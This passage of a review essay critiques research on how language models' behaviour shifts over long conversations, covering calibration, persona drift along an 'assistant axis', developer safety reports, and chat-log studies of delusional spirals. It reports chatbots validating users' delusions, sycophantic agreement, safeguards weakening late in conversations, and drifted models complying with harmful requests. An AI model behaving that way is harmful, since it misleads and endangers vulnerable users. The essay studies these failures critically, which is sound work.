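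The study also reports calibration error, the gap between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. The calculation sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Gemini's error was .327 in the first fresh conversation and .005 in the second, and it stayed near zero after that. In the continued conversation, it went from .331 at the start to .333 at the end. Harshavardhan concludes that Gemini's calibration naturally improves when it is asked a question again, and that building on its own answers prevents this improvement.

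The fresh conversations share no memory, so Gemini can't have improved by being asked the question again. The fall from .327 to .005 must therefore come from the measure or the sample.

The whole apparent improvement could come from five answers that the scorer marked wrong in the first conversation and right in the second. Gemini was almost completely confident in nearly all its answers. If the scorer marks 10 of 15 answers right and average confidence is 99.4%, the error is .994 − .667 = .327. If the scorer marks all 15 right and average confidence is 99.5%, the error is .005.

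The five open-ended questions have no single correct answer, but the study scored them as right or wrong. Harshavardhan acknowledges that this scoring may be noisy.

The error in the continued conversation varied from turn to turn, although the paper describes it as flat. It went from .331 to .199, .332, .066 and .333, which matches five, three, five, one and five wrong answers. In all three models, it fell at the second and fourth turns and rose at the third and fifth. Three different models are unlikely to share that pattern unless the scoring or the follow-up prompts cause it.

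Repeating the question in fresh conversations was still the right control. It showed that the measure varies widely even across fresh conversations, so GPT-5.2's rise from .355 to .629 in the continued conversation is not good evidence of a real loss of calibration.

### Paired baselines

Conversations vary in difficulty, which can hide a modest effect of history. A paired baseline controls for this by running each conversation twice, changing only the history, and taking the difference for each pair.

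With 200 conversations per arm and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between arms is about 10 points if the arms contain different conversations. Using the same conversations in both arms reduces it to about 4 points if the paired scores correlate at .8.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, used this method to find out what happens when one model takes over another's conversation. Model A wrote every reply except the last, and model B wrote the last. The comparison was a conversation in which B wrote everything:

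switch effect = B's score after A's replies − B's score after its own replies

The experiment covered every pairing of nine models, using 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds requirements such as a length limit, and the last reply has to meet all of them. In CoQA, the model answers a series of questions about a passage. Of the 72 pairings of different models, 18 had a statistically significant effect on Multi-IF and 16 on CoQA, while about four would be expected by chance on each.

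GPT-5 nano scored 6.1 to 13.1 points higher on Multi-IF when the earlier replies in the conversation came from any of the other eight models rather than from itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7.6 points lower after GPT-5 nano's replies than after its own. Models probably build on good earlier replies and repeat the mistakes in bad ones.

The CoQA result is closer to commitment because the passage stayed in the context, where the last model could always check it. DeepSeek V3.2 still scored 4.5 points lower after GPT-5 nano's answers than after its own. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes treats earlier answers as settled and stays consistent with them instead of going back to the passage.

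Both arms contain a history, so the switch effect measures how the content of the earlier replies changes later behaviour, but not whether having a history changes it. It also can't show whether a model sticks more closely to its own answers than to answers from another source, because the transcript presents all the earlier replies as the model's own.

Measuring the effect of having a history at all requires using the same request on its own as the baseline, as Graf and colleagues did. They also compared the replies given with and without a history against a fixed set of GPT-4 replies, and for some models the two baselines gave opposite results.

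Llama 3.1 8B seemed to do slightly better with a conversation history when its replies were compared with GPT-4's, winning 18.7% of comparisons with a history and 16.3% without one. But when its replies with a history were compared directly with its own single-turn replies, they won only 40.2% of the time, which suggests that the history made them worse. The direct comparison is better evidence about the effect of history, but reply length may have affected it because it uses plain win rates, while the scores against GPT-4 are corrected for length.

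Much of the loss may come from too little training on multi-turn conversations rather than from anything like commitment. When the researchers trained a version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 more of these conversations, its win rate against its own single-turn replies rose from 30.1% to 42.9%.

### Whether length does harm by itself

Longer conversations usually have more content as well as more turns. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, tried to separate the effects of the two by asking models 999 yes-or-no questions, either alone or at the end of conversations of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns were procedural exchanges with no relevant content, discussion of related topics, discussion of invented things, or attempts to steer the model towards the wrong answer. The models could also answer "I don't know".

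With procedural filler, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers rose with conversation length in all three models. The only significant decline was in Qwen2.5-7B after misleading turns. Each turn lowered the log-odds of a correct rather than an incorrect answer by an estimated 0.015, so over 20 extra turns the odds would fall by about 26%. The model also answered "I don't know" less often as those conversations grew longer.

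This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that length alone lowered most models' accuracy on the running-total task. But a model needs its earlier results to keep a running total, while it can answer a yes-or-no question after small talk without using the earlier turns. Length may therefore do more harm when the task depends on earlier turns, as it does in a gated prompt.

The models in the yes-or-no experiment were also small and fairly weak. DeepSeek-LLM-7B answered only 14% of the questions correctly when they were asked alone, so almost any change in context could have helped it. Procedural filler may also teach a model how to reply, so its effect can't be attributed to length alone. The results do show that when performance falls late in a conversation, length isn't necessarily the cause.

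### Directions inside the network

Measurements inside the model can track a conversation without interrupting it with questions. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that some traits correspond to directions in these activations, meaning that a particular combination of the numbers rises when the model expresses the trait.

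*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a method of finding such directions. The experimenter collects replies that express a trait and replies that express its opposite, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, applied this method turn by turn to six traits in Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated a score just before each reply:

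score = (a · v) / (v · v)

Here a is the list of activations at the end of the user's message, v is the trait's direction, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The score measures how much of the trait's direction the activations contain.

They checked the scores with system prompts that called for ten levels of each trait, and the scores tracked those levels closely. They then simulated conversations of 12 messages in random order, each written to bring out one trait or its opposite. With an ordinary assistant prompt, a message designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while one designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06.

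These changes are responses to single messages, so they are not drift in the usual sense. They show that a score can move a long way in one turn without a series of earlier agreements.

Internal measurements also show how much a question can change what it measures. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tracked internal directions for four states, such as happy versus sad, over 100 ten-turn conversations in each of eight models. The scores for happiness, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations between the first and last turns. When the researchers asked the models to rate the same states, the ratings rose.

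The change seemed largest between the first and second turns, and focus showed no clear drift after that. Comparing only the first and last turns can therefore make the effect of having any earlier turn look like a gradual build-up.

Asking for a rating shifted the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, far more than ten turns of conversation did. A question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much, so the shift may partly reflect preparation to output a number. Martorell and Bianchi kept their questions out of the continuing conversation. This is a good rule for any before-and-after design, because the model may copy its first answer if the question and answer stay in the transcript.

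### The assistant axis

Chat models normally reply as a helpful assistant, but they can take on other characters. Persona drift is a gradual move away from the character that a developer or user has set. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), the researchers suspected that the model drifted because the influence of its instructions faded.

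Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in the models' activations that measures this kind of drift. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. They subtracted the average activations across the roles from the average when the model replied as itself. This difference is the assistant axis, and a high position on it means the model is close to its usual character.

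Other models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three tested models and with three different models playing the user.

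Fading instructions can't easily explain this result, because the models had no system prompt and their usual character came from training.

The position on the axis also seems to affect behaviour. The researchers set a minimum position, τ, and adjusted the activations h whenever they fell below it along the axis v:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

The intervention changes nothing if the position is already above the minimum. In Qwen and Llama, it reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a harmful role, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

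### Why movement along a direction is not commitment

A model can move steadily along the assistant axis because the user's messages are changing. Lu and colleagues found that the meaning of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before.

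That conclusion is plausible, but the two figures don't settle it. In a therapy-like conversation, each message tends to resemble the last, so the latest message would say little about the change from one reply to the next even if earlier positions had no influence. A better analysis would include both possible causes:

position now = effect of the latest message + k × previous position

If k is zero, the previous position adds no information beyond the latest message. If k is above zero, something carries over from the earlier turns, but it could be any of their content and not specifically the model's own replies. The cleanest test would be to put the same final message after different histories, as in the behavioural experiments.

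One of the researchers' case studies suggests that the position can recover quickly. After a prompt had assigned Qwen a harmful role, a series of practical questions brought it back towards its usual character. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts, although it had consistently answered such requests earlier. A strong commitment to the role should have been harder to undo.

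In another experiment, Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role, asked an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the model's usual character, the more often the model complied with the harmful request, with correlations of .39 to .52. But the role instruction was still in the context for the second reply, so it could have caused both the first reply and the later compliance without one affecting the other.

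A score can also change because its direction overlaps with another. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, moving two units along one raises the score on the other by one unit. A change in tone could therefore raise a "sycophancy" score. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes a correction that estimates this passive movement from random directions and subtracts it.

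A deeper problem is that a direction may change meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. After a conversation in which the model had seemed to claim consciousness, false answers to questions on that subject scored as more factual than true ones along this direction, but it still separated true answers from false ones on general science questions.

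The model's answers had changed too. Its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions, but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general facts. A lie detector based on the direction would not have flagged the new answers.

Most of these conversations were transcripts that Gemma had not produced, but a conversation with Gemma itself had a similar effect. This similarity doesn't rule out commitment, because a planted "yes" appears in the transcript just as a real one does. A more informative test used a transcript of two copies of a model arguing about whether they were conscious. The representation of the answers flipped back and forth as each side spoke. If earlier statements had built up a commitment, the later flips should have been harder to produce.

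Stories, even one about a language model becoming conscious, changed the representations much less than conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing whatever role the conversation suggests, rather than changing its beliefs. They tested only a few conversations and have not shown that the assistant axis changes its meaning in the same way. But a steady slope on a graph of positions is reliable only if the direction means the same thing at turn 15 as at turn 1.

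Armstrong's experiment comes closer to providing evidence of commitment inside the model, because it changed one earlier answer and traced the effect to a pattern of internal activity. None of the long-conversation studies has changed an earlier agreement in this way while tracking the model's position.

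## Records of conversations with deployed systems

In a laboratory experiment on long conversations, a script or another model usually plays the user, and the experimenter decides when to stop. In real conversations, the user decides when to stop, so they can be far longer, and they can concern decisions with lasting effects on the user's life. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some of these people had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months.

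In these records, the users who get an early "yes" from the model are not chosen at random. Researchers also often have no baseline request made without the earlier turns, because a late message such as "So should I send it?" means little at the start of a new conversation.

### Why later turns differ from earlier ones

Users who are determined to get a particular answer may continue a conversation for longer than others. The average reply can then change over a conversation even if the model treats each kind of user the same way throughout.

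Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a business idea. A hundred are determined to hear that the idea is brilliant, and the chatbot agrees in 60% of its replies to them. The other 900 are only curious, and it agrees in 10% of its replies to them. After each reply, 98% of the determined users and 80% of the curious users continue the conversation.

| Turn (invented numbers) | Curious users left | Determined users left | Replies that agree |
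|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 15% |
| 10 | 121 | 83 | 30% |
| 20 | 13 | 68 | 52% |

Agreement more than triples even though the chatbot's tendencies never change. Counting only the conversations that pass a gate causes the same problem, but here the users select themselves.

Following the same conversations from start to finish helps. In the example, the 81 users who reach turn 20 also got agreement about 52% of the time at turn 1, so the apparent rise disappears. This works only if the chatbot's replies don't affect whether users stay. If users leave when it disagrees, those who remain at turn 20 will have received more agreement than usual early on, partly by luck, and the chatbot could seem to become less agreeable. The requests may also change, with users asking for more as the conversation goes on.

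### What developers report

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Since the weights stay fixed, the training presumably has less influence on later replies. OpenAI did not report how often this happens or how long a conversation must be before it does.

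Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported "over 95% reliability" on long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI does not say whether it counted replies or whole conversations. If each reply is safe 95% of the time and failures are independent, about 64% of conversations with 20 risky requests would contain at least one failure.

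OpenAI had also begun to reroute sensitive conversations to safer models, so if ChatGPT's replies become more careful late in a conversation, a different model may be writing them.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gives the newest figures. Safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

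The May update also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about serious warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. Earlier conversations may therefore affect how ChatGPT responds to a request in a new chat. Some changes in behaviour during a conversation are also intended, because OpenAI wants ChatGPT to become more cautious when earlier messages make a later request more worrying.

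In December 2025, Anthropic published three kinds of test on suicide and self-harm, all run without Claude's usual system prompt. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Conversations of several turns | Continuing a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
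| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The models score nearly the same on single messages but differ by up to 30 points over several turns, so single-message tests alone would have missed most of the difference between them. The single-message and multi-turn tests used different scenarios and standards, so the drop from the first column to the second doesn't measure the effect of conversation length.

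For the last column, Anthropic took conversations that users had shared through a feedback button, some of which older models had handled badly, and had each model continue them. Anthropic says a model reads the earlier dialogue as its own and tries to stay consistent with it, which makes changing direction harder. This is a claim about progressive commitment, but confirming it would require a second version of the test with the same user messages and different earlier replies. Opus 4.5 even did better here than in the ordinary multi-turn conversations.

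In a similar test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic thinks Haiku did better because its training emphasized pushing back more. Anthropic did not limit the test to conversations in which the older model had gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction.

### A week of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude could reduce a user's autonomy by distorting their beliefs, making value judgements for them or taking over personal decisions.

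A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

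To study change over turns, the researchers used software to group short summaries of the moderate and severe conversations. They then used Opus 4.5 to classify the problem in each group as growing or stable, based on a description of the group.

| Possible harm | Conversations | Group descriptions | Course of most conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 7,200 | 132 | Escalating |
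| Value judgements made for the user | 7,883 | 141 | Stable |
| Decisions taken over | 13,172 | 235 | Stable |

Each description covers about 55 conversations on average, so "escalating" is a broad label rather than a comparison of early and late turns. The researchers chose conversations that became at least moderately worrying, which could also favour those that grew worse. But they chose all three kinds this way, and two were mostly stable, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. A user who opens with "Am I wrong?" has also already handed the judgement to the model, which leaves less room for escalation.

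Sharma and colleagues found that users typically sought validation for a belief, received it and then built on it. Because the users' claims grew as the conversation went on, this finding does not show that Claude became more willing to validate the same claim.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. If users also stay longer when they like the replies, the model's replies partly determine how long a conversation lasts, and following the same conversations over time won't fully remove the selection problem.

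### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 include allegations of dependency, delusions and suicide. Chat logs can at least show what users and chatbots wrote to each other.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected logs from 19 people through a survey, a support group and referrals from journalists. They left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the logs can't show how common delusional conversations are or how a typical long conversation develops. A language model applied 28 codes to 391,562 messages, reading each one with the three messages before it. It marked 15.5% of user messages as delusional and 21.2% of chatbot messages as implying that the chatbot was sentient. In a sample of messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

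After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It would be easy to conclude that such messages keep people talking. But the analysis controlled for each message's relative position in the conversation. If that means the fraction already completed, then:

messages remaining = (1 − fraction completed) × total length

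If two messages are the same fraction of the way through their conversations, the one with twice as many messages remaining is in a conversation twice as long. The analysis therefore shows that romantic messages appear in longer conversations, but does not show that they make conversations longer. The researchers say that such topics could cause heavy use or result from it. Controlling for the number of messages so far would be a better test of what happens after a romantic message.

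One participant asked a chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted the text into several new conversations and kept revising it. In effect, the participant manually carried an earlier commitment from one conversation to the next.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used what appears to be nearly the same set of logs to estimate how earlier messages affected later ones. Their model for the chatbot's side has this form:

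log-odds that the next reply endorses a delusion = baseline + influence of the user's earlier messages + influence of the chatbot's earlier replies

The user's side works the same way. Each delusional message adds influence, which then fades. The half-life is the number of later turns the affected speaker takes before half of that influence is gone.

| Influence | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence, in log-odds |
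|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| User on themselves | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 |

The chatbot's own earlier replies had the largest accumulated influence, and on average they roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply. Mehta and colleagues call this "self-consistency maintenance". Taken at face value, this finding is the strongest sign of progressive commitment in records of real use.

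Much of the chatbot's greater influence comes from endorsing delusions more often than users did, in 28.6% of its messages compared with 15.3% of theirs. The estimated strength of a single message was similar, at 1.25 for the chatbot's influence on itself and 1.01 for the user's.

Differences in topic between conversations could also look like self-influence. Suppose a user has equally long conversations about mysticism and recipes, and the chatbot endorses a delusion in 60% of its replies about mysticism and none about recipes. Even if no reply affects the next, the chance of a delusional reply is 60% after another delusional reply but only 17% after an ordinary one. The statistical model accounted for differences between users but not between one user's conversations, so its estimate of self-influence could include this effect of topic.

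The language model that labelled each message also saw the three messages before it, so a delusional message could have made the model more likely to label the next one delusional. Mehta and colleagues say that their results show dependence over time, which is necessary for a causal effect but doesn't prove one.

### Replaying real transcripts

Giving different models the same transcript removes the problem of user self-selection. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 passages of up to about 20 messages from 18 users' logs. At each user message, a newer model wrote a reply and a judge model scored it. They then returned to the original transcript for the next message, so the new replies never changed the conversation.

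Every model tested produced less delusional content than the original chatbots had, including GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. Delusional content appeared in 86.2% of the original replies and 50.3% of GPT-4o's new replies.

The researchers had chosen passages that were harmful, so some improvement was inevitable, just as requests chosen because a model refused them tend to get more compliance on a second try. Missing system prompts and saved memories may also have contributed. GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is therefore better compared with 50.3% than with 86.2%, and the difference is still large.

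The researchers also added earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. But only long conversations have 350 earlier messages, so the two rates may come from different sets of conversations. The paper addresses this with companion charts that use a uniform sample.

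Another analysis controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. Each 100 added messages still raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4 points, with no clear effect on sycophancy. So the chatbot's imitation of its earlier replies doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Length alone may not explain it either, because the added messages also contain more of the user's beliefs and distress.

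A replay that changes only one earlier reply would be a more direct test of commitment. Suppose a chatbot told a user that their theory was a breakthrough. An experimenter could replace that reply with one of equal length that takes no position, then collect many replies to the user's next message, x, under both histories:

effect = p(endorse | x, original history) − p(endorse | x, history with one reply changed)

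The user is equally determined in both versions, so a difference in the model's next reply would show that the earlier endorsement affected it. A third version could credit the endorsement to someone else, to test whether the useful information in it explains the effect.

The user's next message has to make sense after every version of the altered reply. A message such as "I knew you'd agree" would restore the endorsement that the experimenter had removed. This requirement is harder to meet when the altered reply is further from the message being tested, because the user wrote everything in between in response to the original conversation. A replay also can't show what the user would have written after a more cautious reply, or whether they would have continued the conversation.
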